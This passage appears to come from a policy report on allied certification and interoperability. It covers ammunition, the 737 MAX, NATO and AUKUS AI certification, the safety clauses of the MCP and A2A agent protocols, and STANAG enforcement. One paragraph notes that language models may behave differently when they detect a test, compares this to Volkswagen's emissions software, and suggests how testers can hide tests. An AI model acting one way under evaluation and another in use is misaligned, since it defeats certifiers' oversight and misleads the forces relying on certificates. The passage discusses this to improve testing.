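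Several groups of allies are now trying to cut the duplication for larger calibres. Under a €50 million programme described in European Defence Agency's *EDA to coordinate ammunition qualification tests* (2026), 155 mm ammunition tested in one EU state would not need another test elsewhere in the Union. Four Nordic countries have agreed to harmonise their certification, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Nordic countries strengthen defence cooperation with unified ammunition certification*, and NATO has its own recognition programme. NATO (2026) also announced that nine allies had agreed in July 2026 to develop a prototype of a generic, fully interchangeable 155 mm round, which would instead reduce the number of combinations. Still, when the alliance was almost 74 years old, Ferran and Hollands's review *Novel Approaches to S3 Assessment* (2023) counted mutual recognition among the "novel"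 ways in which nations depart from NATO's model process.

#### What an older agreement required

By 1979, the NATO allies had worked out most of what they needed to accept each other's safety certificates. NATO's catalogue of interchangeable ammunition then applied only to emergencies in war, and the United States wanted to share ammunition in training with Germany, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium and France. *Safety and Interoperability Agreements on Bilateral Use of Artillery, Tank, and Mortar* (Pryor, 1979) reports that the negotiators considered 48 weapon systems. They dropped 19 because the two countries concerned did not both have them. Of the remaining 29, they approved 20, found four unsuitable for training and judged five unsafe.

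American engineers visited each country to compare designs, production checks and accident records. The governments exchanged technical data on every approved component and promised to keep reporting design changes, malfunctions and the results of investigations. These promises mattered because many allies were working from outdated copies of the American designs. Belgian stock reports listed one mortar projectile under the wrong designation, and the Americans refused to fire the charge that actually came with it because it might detonate and burst the tube.

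Engineers on both sides also wrongly judged that a German primer would cause no trouble, though it contained a different material from its American equivalent. When American troops used it in an 8-inch gun, two rounds misfired and many others needed several pulls of the firing cord. The joint firings exposed the error, and the agreement required both governments to report it.

### Civil aircraft

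Aviation regulators have taken recognition much further than armies have. The state where a company designs an airliner issues a *type certificate*, a finding that the design meets the safety requirements. Other states *validate* it by issuing their own certificate, based largely on the first. Under an agreement in force since 2011, American and European regulators concentrate on a design's new features and on points where their rules differ, and rely on each other for much of the rest. Without such agreements, an airliner might need dozens of full certification programmes, each lasting years.

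#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor that gave wrong readings.

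The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chair of the US accident investigation board, led the panel, which included NASA and nine foreign regulators. In October 2019 the panel reported that Boeing's certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without updating all the documents, and the information was scattered among so many of them that it was difficult to judge whether the design complied. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it.

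The FAA delegates much of its work to employees of the manufacturer, and the panel found signs that some of those at Boeing had come under undue pressure. The panel also criticised the standard applied to the MAX. The FAA had approved the aircraft as an amendment to a 1967 type certificate, which allowed unchanged parts to meet older requirements, and the panel wanted regulators to consider how changes affect the aircraft as a whole.

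So the first certificate was weak, and regulators abroad who recognized it accepted its weaknesses too. EASA could choose to examine new features for itself only if somebody identified them as new and important. A congressional investigation later published minutes from a 2013 Boeing meeting in which staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more work on certification and pilot training, so they preferred to describe it as an addition to an existing function. Regulators around the world then approved the aircraft, though few of them had studied MCAS, its most dangerous feature.

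#### Europe's second look

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, and told the FAA that it would not delegate approval of the repairs. It carried out its own design review, which went well beyond MCAS, and flew its own tests in September 2020. It let the aircraft return on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did. Its conditions differed slightly from the FAA's. For example, EASA allowed crews to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and for a time it barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landings.

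Europe also relied less on the recognition agreement for later aircraft, though the agreement stayed in force. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the agency would involve itself more deeply in American projects and assess the most safety-critical parts itself.

A simple calculation supports this compromise. Suppose five regulators each have a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If one tests the aircraft and the other four accept its certificate, the fault has a 10% chance of getting through everywhere. If two test it independently and share their findings, the chance falls to 1%, and if all five do, it falls to one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). The second test therefore provides most of the benefit, and two tests cost far less than five. But the calculation assumes independence, and a second regulator who reads the same incomplete file will probably miss the same fault. The second regulator therefore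 needs its own data, such as the results of EASA's flight tests.

### Certifying AI for an ally

#### NATO's certification standard

On 7 February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose members include lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists, started work on a similar certification standard for AI. According to NATO (2023), the standard would turn the Principles of Responsible Use into "concrete checks and balances", particularly for governability, traceability and reliability. The board planned to finish it by the end of that year.

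Whether it did is unclear. In the revised AI strategy of July 2024, a recommended baseline for testing and certifying AI was still to come, which suggests the work was either late or narrower than the announcement implied.

Under the board's terms of reference, which NATO has published, a finished standard would give an ally little to recognise. It is to be a process standard, covering how people develop and manage a system, and two teams can follow the same process and produce models with very different error rates. Project leaders within NATO are to assess their own adherence to the principles periodically, which is not equivalent to a finding by a designated body. NATO's own organisations must comply with the standard once the board issues it, but allies may choose whether to use it. It would therefore presumably apply to NATO's Maven system but not to the one Poland is buying.

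The terms also require the board to avoid unnecessary barriers to adopting AI "at the speed of relevance". Concern about such barriers is reasonable, since requalification has hindered the exchange of tank rounds, but the requirement makes a demanding test less likely.

#### The AUKUS trials

The AUKUS partners, Australia, Britain and the United States, have already exchanged AI models, during an April 2023 trial at Upavon in southern England. A mixed group of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles worked together to find and track military targets, and the partners retrained some of the models while the aircraft were in flight. The three countries later announced plans to run common AI algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from each nation's submarine-hunting buoys.

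A trial on a closed range can do without a certificate because the engineers who built the models are nearby, but operational use cannot. The three governments do not seem to have published a common test that an exchanged model must pass, either before its first flight or after retraining. They do have a legal framework for such a test. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists a multinational test programme that joins the three with Canada and New Zealand, as well as agreements between the United States and eleven countries, including Australia and Britain. These allow partners to use each other's test facilities for a fee and to test jointly. The governments would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

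Retraining in flight is an extreme case for certification because the model changes between takeoff and landing. The partners could instead certify the limits around the model. If a separate circuit confines the aircraft to an agreed area and blocks weapon release, retraining the model cannot remove those restrictions.

#### Why AI is harder to certify than a shell

Ammunition testers can make up for a small sample by making the test harsher. More heat and vibration are generally worse for a shell, so one that survives extreme conditions will probably survive ordinary ones. Testers of AI models have no such scale of severity. A model that copes with thick fog may fail in light snow, so they can't test it on the most severe image and infer how it will handle the rest. Stanley-Lockman observes that test results for many AI techniques, especially deep learning, hold only for the context in which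 the tests took place. She sees this as an argument for testing on allied ranges, because predictable performance in an unfamiliar setting is better evidence than another success at home.

A system may also behave differently when it is under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, the classic example, contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Type approval from one EU country allowed a car to be sold in all the others, so recognition spread this error as well.

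A language model may behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody designed it to. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, for instance because test prompts are tidier. Testers can make this harder by replaying recorded missions, including their typing errors and missing data, and by mixing test cases into ordinary work. Proving that a model had not detected the test would still be difficult.

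Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle than it was for Pryor's engineers. An ally given a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, whereas an ally given the drawings of a shell still has to build a factory. The training data may also include intelligence that the owner has no right to share. Owners will therefore prefer to let allied testers query the model on the owner's premises, which can reveal bad answers but seldom shows what caused them. A certificate could at least include a hash of the weights, so that inspectors can later confirm that the model in service is the one that passed. It would also have to cover the instructions, tools and databases around the model, because a change to any of them can alter the model's behaviour without changing the hash.

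#### A certificate overtaken by an update

Frequent updates may be the hardest of these problems for an alliance to manage. GPT-4 took 18 months to reach the U.S. government's top-secret cloud, but the Pentagon now plans to make its 30-day target for fielding new models a primary criterion in buying them, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

Suppose that a supplier releases a new model every T days, that the user fields each one f days after its release, and that certification, including the ally's review, takes c days from release. A model then serves from day f until its successor replaces it on day T + f. If c lies between those two dates, the share of its service during which it has a certificate is:

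(T + f − c) / T

Suppose a new model is released every 60 days, fielding takes 30 days and certification takes 90. No model is then certified while in service, because each certificate is issued on the day its model is replaced. If certifiers halve their time to 45 days, each model is certified for 75% of its time in service, but still spends its first 15 days in service without a certificate.

Letting the old certificate stand can be dangerous even if the supplier can show an ally that the new model is better. In an invented example, American testers give a targeting model 1,000 images of civilian vehicles and count how many it mistakes for military ones. They certify any version with an error rate of 3% or less, and Norway recognises the certificate.

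| Images | Errors before the update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 900 on bare ground | 27 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 in snow | 3 (3%) | 12 (12%) |
| All 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 21 (2.1%) |

The update cuts the overall error rate by almost a third, so the supplier can truthfully call it an improvement. But in a Norwegian winter, the updated model is four times as likely as before to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. The certificate relies on an average error rate that doesn't reflect the conditions where Norway would use the system, even though nobody has broken the standard or hidden anything.

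The allies could freeze the version on shared systems until the new certificate arrives. This is simple, but it would leave known faults in service, and American commanders would have to use an older model with their allies than at home. A better arrangement would combine the regular sampling used for rifle ammunition with the 1979 agreements' duty to report changes. The supplier would give notice of each update, with test results broken down by terrain and season, and Norway would run its own short test before accepting it.

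Norway could run that test in minutes, so it would fit even a 30-day schedule. If Norway keeps 100 snow images secret and rejects any version that gets eight or more wrong, it will catch the worse model 92% of the time and reject one as good as the original only about 1% of the time. Norway would need to replace the images regularly, or suppliers would learn from the rejections what they contain.

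A short test will probably miss rare faults. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 images, a test of 100 images has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Finding such faults takes long tests, and frequent updates to the model leave no time for them. The allies should therefore apply long tests to parts that seldom change, such as the autopilot and the circuit that blocks weapon release. They could then recognise each other's certificates for these parts for years, and treat approval of the model itself as expiring with the next update.

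## Safety clauses in AI agent protocols

Approval of an AI model may expire when the model is next updated, but the protocol connecting it to other systems stays the same for months, and the protocol's clauses apply to whichever model uses it. If the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) required agents to keep records, stop on command and stay within limits, allies could expect any conforming agent to do all three.

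Both protocols mark their clauses with keywords defined by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a valid reason, and MAY or OPTIONAL marks a free choice. Nobody has to approve the developer's reason for setting aside a SHOULD clause, so a standard cannot use one to ensure a safety property.

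### The clauses in force

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. A2A's current version is 1.0.0, which AI Era's *A2A Protocol* dates to 12 March 2026. (The A2A wording below comes from the project's working file, which may include small later edits.)

| Subject | MCP, version 2026-07-28 | A2A, version 1.0.0, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Client SHOULD log tool use for audit. Server MAY send log messages if the client asks, but new software SHOULD NOT adopt this feature | No duty to log among the core operations. Server MAY return less of a task's history than the client requests |
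| Cancellation | Server SHOULD stop, but MAY ignore the message if the request cannot be cancelled. Over HTTP, it MUST treat a dropped connection as cancellation | Server "will attempt" to cancel (no keyword) |
| Cancellation of long tasks | Server MUST acknowledge the request but need not stop (optional Tasks extension, undated draft) | As above |
| User consent | A human SHOULD be able to deny tool calls. Client SHOULD ask before sensitive operations | None among the core operations |
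| Identity | Client and server SHOULD name themselves in each message. Server MUST support a request for its identity | Server MUST reject missing or invalid credentials. An agent's card MAY carry a signature, which clients SHOULD verify |
| Permissions | Authorisation is OPTIONAL. Where it is in use, server MUST validate tokens. Server MUST have "proper access controls" | Server MUST refuse a client that lacks permission, and MUST list only the tasks that the client may see |

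The strictest clauses mostly concern things that the other side can see. An MCP server can tell whether a request carries a valid token, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires it to check (MUST) wherever the two sides use authorisation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends (SHOULD) that a person approve the request and that the client record it, neither of which the server can verify.

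Two exceptions are access controls and limits on how often a client may call a tool, both of which servers MUST implement. But the specification doesn't define "proper" controls or set a number for the limit, so a server that allowed a million calls an hour could claim to conform.

MCP's logging feature is being phased out. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server may send log messages only for a request that asks for them, and even then it can choose not to. The documentation for the official Python software kit says "nothing in-protocol replaces it" (Model Context Protocol). The loss is limited because the feature carried debugging messages and never required anyone to keep a record. The July version also documents how to pass along OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers.

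### One request from discovery to result

Suppose a Norwegian planning agent needs 20,000 litres of fuel from a Polish depot, whose booking system sits behind an MCP server. The request goes through these steps:

1. **Discovery.** The client, the part of the agent's software that handles MCP messages, may ask the server for its identity, capabilities and supported versions. The server MUST support this request, but the client need not make it.
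2. **Listing.** The client asks which tools are available, and the server MUST reply. It may show only the tools that the client's permissions cover. A tool can come with annotations that describe its behaviour, and the client MUST treat these as untrusted unless it trusts the server.
3. **Approval.** The model picks the tool that reserves fuel. A person SHOULD be able to refuse, and the client SHOULD first show that person the details of the order.
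4. **Call.** If the two sides use MCP's authorisation, the request MUST carry a token, and the server MUST check that the token is valid and meant for that server. The server MUST also validate the order's inputs.
5. **Work.** The server makes the booking, or returns a task number that the client can use to check on progress. If a Norwegian officer cancels, the server SHOULD stop an ordinary request.
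6. **Result.** The server SHOULD name itself in its reply. The client SHOULD check the reply before passing it to the model, and SHOULD log the call.

Both sides could therefore conform although nobody was able to refuse the order, nobody could stop it and the client kept no record.

The table's one MUST for ordinary requests makes cancellation look stronger than it is. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires the server to treat a dropped HTTP connection as a cancellation, but apparently a cancellation still means only that the server SHOULD stop. A client that loses the connection before the result arrives must also send the request again under a new number (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the depot had already made the first booking and didn't recognise the second request as a repeat, it would send the fuel twice.

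Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server asked to cancel a long task "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and the client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it has requested cancellation. A Norwegian officer's screen could therefore show an order as cancelled while a tanker was still on the road. An alliance could fix part of this by requiring the client to keep checking the task until it ends.

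#### Handing the job to another agent

A2A suits bigger jobs, such as asking a Polish agent to organise the whole resupply. The Norwegian agent reads the Polish agent's card, sends a message, and receives a task that it can track until it ends. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools to each other. Allies with secrets to protect will like this, but it means the Norwegians get the result without a record of how the Polish agent reached it.

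Under A2A's cancellation clause, "success is not guaranteed". If the Polish agent has already used MCP to book the fuel, a Norwegian cancellation has to pass through both protocols, but neither protocol's cancellation text requires the Polish agent to forward it.

If allies added a safety clause to the next version of A2A, it would not apply to old software that sends requests without a version number. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an A2A client must include the version number in every request, and a request without one is treated as version 0.3.

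### How much of MCP the official kits implement

Most developers build on official software kits, one for each programming language, instead of writing the code for MCP themselves. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) examined ten of these kits to see which clauses of the specification each kit implemented.

They first counted 275 clauses in a 2025 version of MCP (dated 8 June in their account, presumably meaning the 18 June version). Of these, 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements, 78 were conditional requirements, such as those that apply only when a server uses HTTP, and 138 were recommendations or options.

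Yang and colleagues group the conditional requirements with the optional clauses, because a developer can avoid them by avoiding the condition. This grouping makes MCP look laxer than it would be for an alliance, which can impose the condition. If allies agree to connect only over HTTP, every clause that begins "when using HTTP" binds all of them. A system that met every condition would face 137 requirements, or 49.8% of the total, though probably no single system meets every condition.

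The analysis of the kits had three stages:

1. A program converted each kit into a common form that lists its functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. This works across languages because a typical clause also pairs a condition with an action: when the list of tools changes, send a notification.
2. For each clause, the program cut out the relevant part of the code, and a language model judged whether that code performed the action under the right condition.
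3. A further analysis tried to separate the gaps that matter for security from the harmless ones.

The second stage reported 1,270 unimplemented clauses, an average of 127 per kit. On average, 86% of the gaps it reported were real (its precision), and it found 87% of the real gaps (its recall). If those averages hold for the whole list, about 1,090 of the reported gaps are real, about 180 are false alarms, and roughly 160 real gaps were missed. The true total would then be around 1,250, close to the number reported.

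The third stage was less informative, since it marked 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps as possible security risks, which gives maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first. Maintainers who were sent a random sample of 26 reports acknowledged 20 and gave five of them high priority. That suggests many of the gaps are worth fixing, although the sample is small.

A kit may leave out a SHOULD clause and still conform. For example, a server that has announced that it reports changes to its tools SHOULD notify clients when the list changes. The TypeScript kit sent this notification, but the Python kit did not. If Norwegian officers had approved an agent for use with ten Polish tools, the client might not be notified of an eleventh if a Polish developer had built the server with the Python kit.

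The study also examined code without running finished agents. A developer can add a confirmation prompt the kit lacks, or fail to use one it has, so the figures describe the parts used to build agents more than the agents themselves.

#### Later versions and conformance tests

MCP has changed since the version that Yang and colleagues studied. The notification about tools is still only recommended (a SHOULD), and now goes only to clients that have subscribed to it. But servers must now state how long a list of tools stays fresh, so a client knows when to ask again. This requirement makes clients less dependent on the recommended notification.

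The November 2025 revision introduced tiers for the official kits, with requirements for feature support and maintenance (Model Context Protocol (2025)). The Ruby kit has since reached version 1.0 and passed all of the project's conformance tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*. The maintainers invited Yang and colleagues to contribute their tool to a proposal on conformance testing.

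A kit can pass every test and still have many gaps, because the pass rate covers only the behaviour tested. Rerunning the study's tool on kits that pass every test would show how many of the gaps remain. Nobody seems to have published such a rerun, so the 1,270 is best read as a figure for 2025. A kit that passes every test can also be used in an agent that never asks anyone for approval.

### What agent developers disclose

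Anyone can inspect the official kits, but finished agents are harder to judge from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers had published about 30 agents by the end of 2025.

The 30 agents were chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be able to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and either widely searched for or made by a significant company. The 30 were 12 chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code, 5 agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 that automate business processes.

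The researchers used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each agent, including its monitoring, emergency stops, the approvals it needs and the interoperability standards it supports. A second researcher reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them gave substantive comments.

Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) had no public information. Across the whole index, 227 of 1,350 fields were blank, so only about 8% of the fields on other subjects appear to have been. The gaps were most common in the categories that matter most for connecting agents safely, which are safety and the agents' interaction with other systems. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

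By default, most of the agents do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Nearly all of them also rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so agents that two allies buy from different companies may share the same faults.

A blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because the researchers ran no tests and a developer may have a good emergency stop that it has never described in public. The index also leaves out internal products and specialised agents, which would exclude most military ones. A buyer can still use the index's fields as a questionnaire, and companies that did not reply to the researchers' email may answer more fully if a NATO contract depends on it.

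### Who could add requirements

#### The Linux Foundation

The most direct way to strengthen a safety clause is through the protocol projects themselves, which the Linux Foundation hosts under its Agentic AI Foundation. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project announced that it would publish a new version every March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Anyone can join a working group and propose a change, and core maintainers decide which proposals to accept.

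Proposals must be final two and a half months before a release. An ally that began drafting a clause on stop commands now would almost certainly miss the March release, but could aim for the one due on 28 September 2027. Planning for that release begins in late January.

This pace fits badly with NATO's. A STANAG that referred to "the latest version" of MCP would commit allies twice a year to text that none of them had ratified, while one that named a fixed version would be out of date within six months. Following the latest version could also mean losing logging, which Model Context Protocol (2026) allows the maintainers to remove in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. On the new schedule, that is the September version. A STANAG could name a fixed version and have a NATO working group review each new one.

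#### The IETF

Much of MCP's security comes from IETF documents. Its authorisation rules combine several of them, including one that requires a client to specify which server a token is for, and OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. MCP cites particular versions of these documents, so a stricter rule from the IETF would reach agents only after MCP's maintainers adopted it.

IETF participants have also submitted drafts on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing unless the IETF takes it up.

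#### NIST

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Its early documents mostly asked for comments, and one was a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary, but it can become binding when American agencies write it into their contracts. A NIST profile that required agents to log tool calls could therefore apply to many of NATO's suppliers without any change to MCP.

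#### Ecma

Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript, approved its Natural Language Interaction Protocol in December 2025. Agents that follow it exchange ordinary language inside a common message format. The core protocol is ECMA-430, but the security profiles are in a separate standard, ECMA-434, which a buyer who wants them must also request.

Protocols that let agents communicate in ordinary language make the agents easier to connect but safety clauses harder to test. A computer can recognise a fixed stop code every time, but an instruction such as "hold off on the fuel for now" could mean cancel the order, delay it, or wait for further instructions. Allies who use such a protocol should keep stop commands in a fixed form.

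### In the protocol or in a layer above it

Developers disagree about whether safety rules belong in the protocol or in a layer above it, such as the harness around a model or a gateway between two networks.

The best argument for putting safety rules in the protocol is that the protocol is the only thing both sides are sure to share. If a rule exists only in one company's harness, an ally that uses a different harness does not get it. The study of the kits supports this, since developers given a choice made different choices. On the news site Forkast, Callahan argues that MCP's July version made matters worse by removing sessions, which linked a client's successive requests. According to Callahan, each developer must now manage that link and its security alone, when many were already neglecting the basics.

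One argument for putting safety requirements in a layer above the protocol is that a protocol can control only messages. Model Context Protocol (2025) states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent and access controls to developers. Changing "SHOULD log" to "MUST log" would not let a Polish server check whether a Norwegian client had logged anything.

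A single rule also suits some uses much better than others. If an agent makes 400 tool calls an hour and a person spends 10 seconds approving each one, an hour's calls take 67 minutes to approve, and the person would soon start approving without reading. A harness can allow weather lookups automatically and ask for approval only on calls involving fuel. Even the notification about changed tools, which Yang and colleagues want kits to implement, is useless to a server whose tools never change.

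The July version also made it easier for gateways to check requests. Each HTTP request now carries the message type and tool name in its header, so a gateway can read them without opening the rest. A server can also mark other details to be copied there. For instance, the depot could mark the quantity of fuel, and a gateway could hold any order above 10,000 litres until an officer approved it.

I think each side is right about different properties. Both systems have to understand a stop message, so it belongs in the protocol, along with its acknowledgement, the sender's identity and the trace identifier. Asking a person, keeping the log and halting the work happen inside one system, so a harness has to do them. The protocol can then carry evidence that the harness has done them.

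That evidence could come partly from hardware. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how some chips can run code in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly which code is running there, which other parties can check against the chip maker's published keys. An ally could use this to confirm that an agent runs an approved harness. The ally would have to trust the chip maker, and would still need testing to show that the harness works.

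#### An allied profile

Allies could adopt MCP with a profile, a document that turns selected recommendations into requirements for allied systems only, without waiting for the whole industry to agree. MCP's extensions would help, because a client declares in each request which extensions it supports, and a server that requires one can reject requests that don't declare it. An allied safety extension could require a deadline for stopping, a safe state and a receipt for the log entry. Extensions are optional for everyone else, so a company that makes a weather tool would not have to implement it. Testers would still have to check each declaration.

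It is unclear how much a stronger keyword achieves by itself, but MCP may soon provide some evidence. Servers that issue tokens currently SHOULD include their identity in replies to clients, and the maintainers expect to make this a MUST in a future version. Researchers could count how many servers comply before and after the change. If compliance rises sharply, allies have good reason to push for stronger wording. If it barely changes, they should work on tests instead, especially for clauses such as logging, where noncompliance is much harder to see.

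## National exceptions and refusal to connect

Stronger wording in a protocol or a STANAG helps only if ignoring it has consequences. Three tools can make members' equipment follow the agreed text. They are *reporting*, in which each member states how far it complies; *inspection*, in which another party checks that compliance; and *exclusion*, in which the others refuse to connect to a member that falls short, as browsers refuse certificates that no log has recorded.

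Reports and inspections can identify systems that lack a safety property, but only exclusion keeps them off the network. NATO relies mostly on reporting. Civil aviation uses all three, and American telephone regulation uses exclusion to enforce a reporting duty.

### Reservations

An ally can attach comments as well as reservations when it ratifies a STANAG. Myriounis, a Greek naval officer who managed NATO standardization for his country's general staff, says in his presentation *Monitoring STANAG Implementation* (2018) that a comment should not limit implementation, so an ally that means to leave out part of a standard has to enter a reservation. An ally promises to implement the whole standard, with a timescale, only when it chooses "ratifying and implementing" from the six possible replies to a STANAG.

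Myriounis also shows how Greece chooses its reply. Officials ask whether the standard relates to a capability Greece has and meets a validated interoperability requirement. They then assess its effect on matters such as training, budgets, national law and intellectual property, and forecast when the forces could implement it. If they can solve only some of the problems, Greece ratifies with reservations. Cost is often a good reason for a reservation, since Myriounis puts the cost of interoperability at up to 40% of a military system's acquisition and maintenance budget.

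A reservation changes what an ally is obliged to do. Under NATO's *AAP-03*, the alliance's standardization directive, allies must implement standards "in accordance with their ratification responses". An ally with a reservation against a stop clause can therefore build drones that ignore the stop message and still fully meet its obligation. An ally that later finds it can't do what it promised must change its response. NATO's senior committees monitor progress and have the mild power to "take actions to encourage" allies to implement the standards that matter most to defence planning. States can also agree to make a particular standard mandatory, according to the Czech Ministry of Defence, and a stop clause would be a good candidate.

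A few reservations affect many connections, because a shared task needs the safety property on both sides. Thirty-two allies form 496 pairs. If four allies reserve against a clause, it binds both sides in only 378 pairs, so an eighth of the allies have weakened almost a quarter of the connections. With 14 reservations, the number Admiral Bauer counted against the 155 mm ammunition standard, the clause would bind both sides in 31% of pairs.

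### The gap between ratifying and implementing

The allies' own reports suggest that many standards stall after ratification. A briefing by NATO (2020) listed eleven doctrine publications and the number of allies that had reported implementing each. The highest number was 14, for a 2008 publication on deploying forces, and the lowest was 5. NATO had 29 members until March 2020, so fewer than half had reported implementing even the most widely implemented publication.

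Some of those allies may have implemented the doctrine without reporting it. The figures are also old, and they concern doctrine more than equipment. But a commander can't tell from a missing report whether an ally follows a standard. The military boards that manage these standards also had poor attendance in 2018, when between 4 and 11 allies, depending on the subject, missed more than half of the meetings.

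The briefing recommended that allies review how their forces use NATO standards, and that exercises and readiness reports measure that use. This would have moved NATO some way from reporting towards inspection. Five years later, *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) found that the alliance still could not measure interoperability fully or accurately. NATO collects a great deal of data at exercises, but in no standard format, so analysts struggle to compare years or nations. Its military headquarters writes an annual report that identifies shortfalls but does not prescribe how to fix them. NATO's lessons database has several hundred entries tagged for interoperability, but no structured way to extract them.

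Unclear standards are probably not the main cause. *Ukraine War Exposing NATO Interoperability Gaps* (Carberry) reports that the British vice-admiral Guy Robinson, then chief of staff at NATO's transformation command, said NATO had communicated its standards clearly enough. The equipment that allies sent to Ukraine still proved less interoperable than they had expected. A British minister told Parliament in October 2025 that NATO would produce an interoperability plan by the end of that year (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Such a plan can set targets, but without an agreed measure nobody can tell which allies have missed them.

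### Federated Mission Networking

NATO does have something close to a gate in Federated Mission Networking (FMN), its framework for building the shared network that allies use on an operation. FMN grew out of the network they built in Afghanistan. It has 40 members, according to the encyclopedia article *Federated Mission Networking*: the 32 allies, seven other nations and NATO's own command structure. FMN issues its technical specifications in numbered versions called spirals, along with instructions for joining and leaving a network.

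NATO's *What is FMN?* explains that members routinely take part in verification events and "may become" participants in a mission network once they reach the required level of compliance. Compliance is therefore a formal condition of entry, but the page doesn't identify who would turn away a member that falls short. It describes a federation without a hierarchy, in which each member accepts the agreed requirements but keeps control of its own systems. An ally could therefore refuse to link its systems to a non-conforming one, even if NATO as a whole had not excluded that system.

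#### The CWIX exercise

CWIX, an annual interoperability exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, is the largest of the verification events. The 2026 edition, held from 8 to 26 June, ran over 30,000 tests on more than 600 capabilities, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). NCIA (2026), NATO's communications agency, reported more than 25,000 tests, perhaps because it published a day before the exercise ended.

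The tests cover the data standards, interfaces, software and procedures that move information between nations. If one ally's radar detects an aircraft, for example, the report has to pass through several national systems and still appear correctly on a shared map. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which runs CWIX, stresses that the receiving nation must also be able to understand, trust and act on the data. Participants also check their systems against particular FMN specifications. NRDC-GR (2026) reported that a NATO corps headquarters in Greece came to verify its systems against Spiral 5.

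CWIX's 600 capabilities form 179,700 possible pairs, so 30,000 tests would cover only about 17% of them even if each test involved a different pair. The actual share is lower because many tests repeat a pair, although many pairs never need to connect.

A failed test does not seem to bar a system. The Joint Force Training Centre describes CWIX as a place to "try-fail-fix and try again". Allied Command Transformation reports that some capabilities worked as intended and others revealed integration problems, but it gives no pass rate and mentions no refusals. Tolerating failure is sensible because the exercise tests experimental systems alongside ones that are nearly ready for operations, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *CWIX 2026* (2026) explains. If failure led to exclusion, engineers would not bring the doubtful systems that most need testing.

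The alliance therefore needs to give systems a separate final test, with consequences, before they join a real network. CWIX has hosted something like it on a small scale. In 2021 many nations tested their systems against the current specifications, but only "a few" came to confirm that they could connect to a deployed network from the first day of a mission, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

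None of the focus areas named in the 2026 announcements concerns stopping an AI system or keeping its logs. Adding both would take fairly little work, because the systems are already connected and their engineers are nearby.

### Airlines from poorly supervised states

Civil aviation also allows national exceptions, but states must report them. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that does not follow an ICAO standard must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that won't change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. ICAO must then tell every other state.

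Other states may refuse to recognise a state's certificates because of a difference. Article 33 obliges states to accept each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortfalls, and the aircraft may enter another country's airspace only with that country's permission. NATO could copy this for AI systems. A drone's certificate would list the safety clauses the drone does not meet, and each ally would decide whether to admit it.

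Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well states supervise their airlines, airports, air traffic control and accident investigations. Auditors ask hundreds of standard questions, and a state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The global average was roughly 70% in 2025. Accident investigation has been among the weakest areas, with an average in the mid-50s. The scores measure a state's capacity to supervise, so a low score does not prove that its airlines are dangerous. If auditors find an immediate risk, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground airlines.

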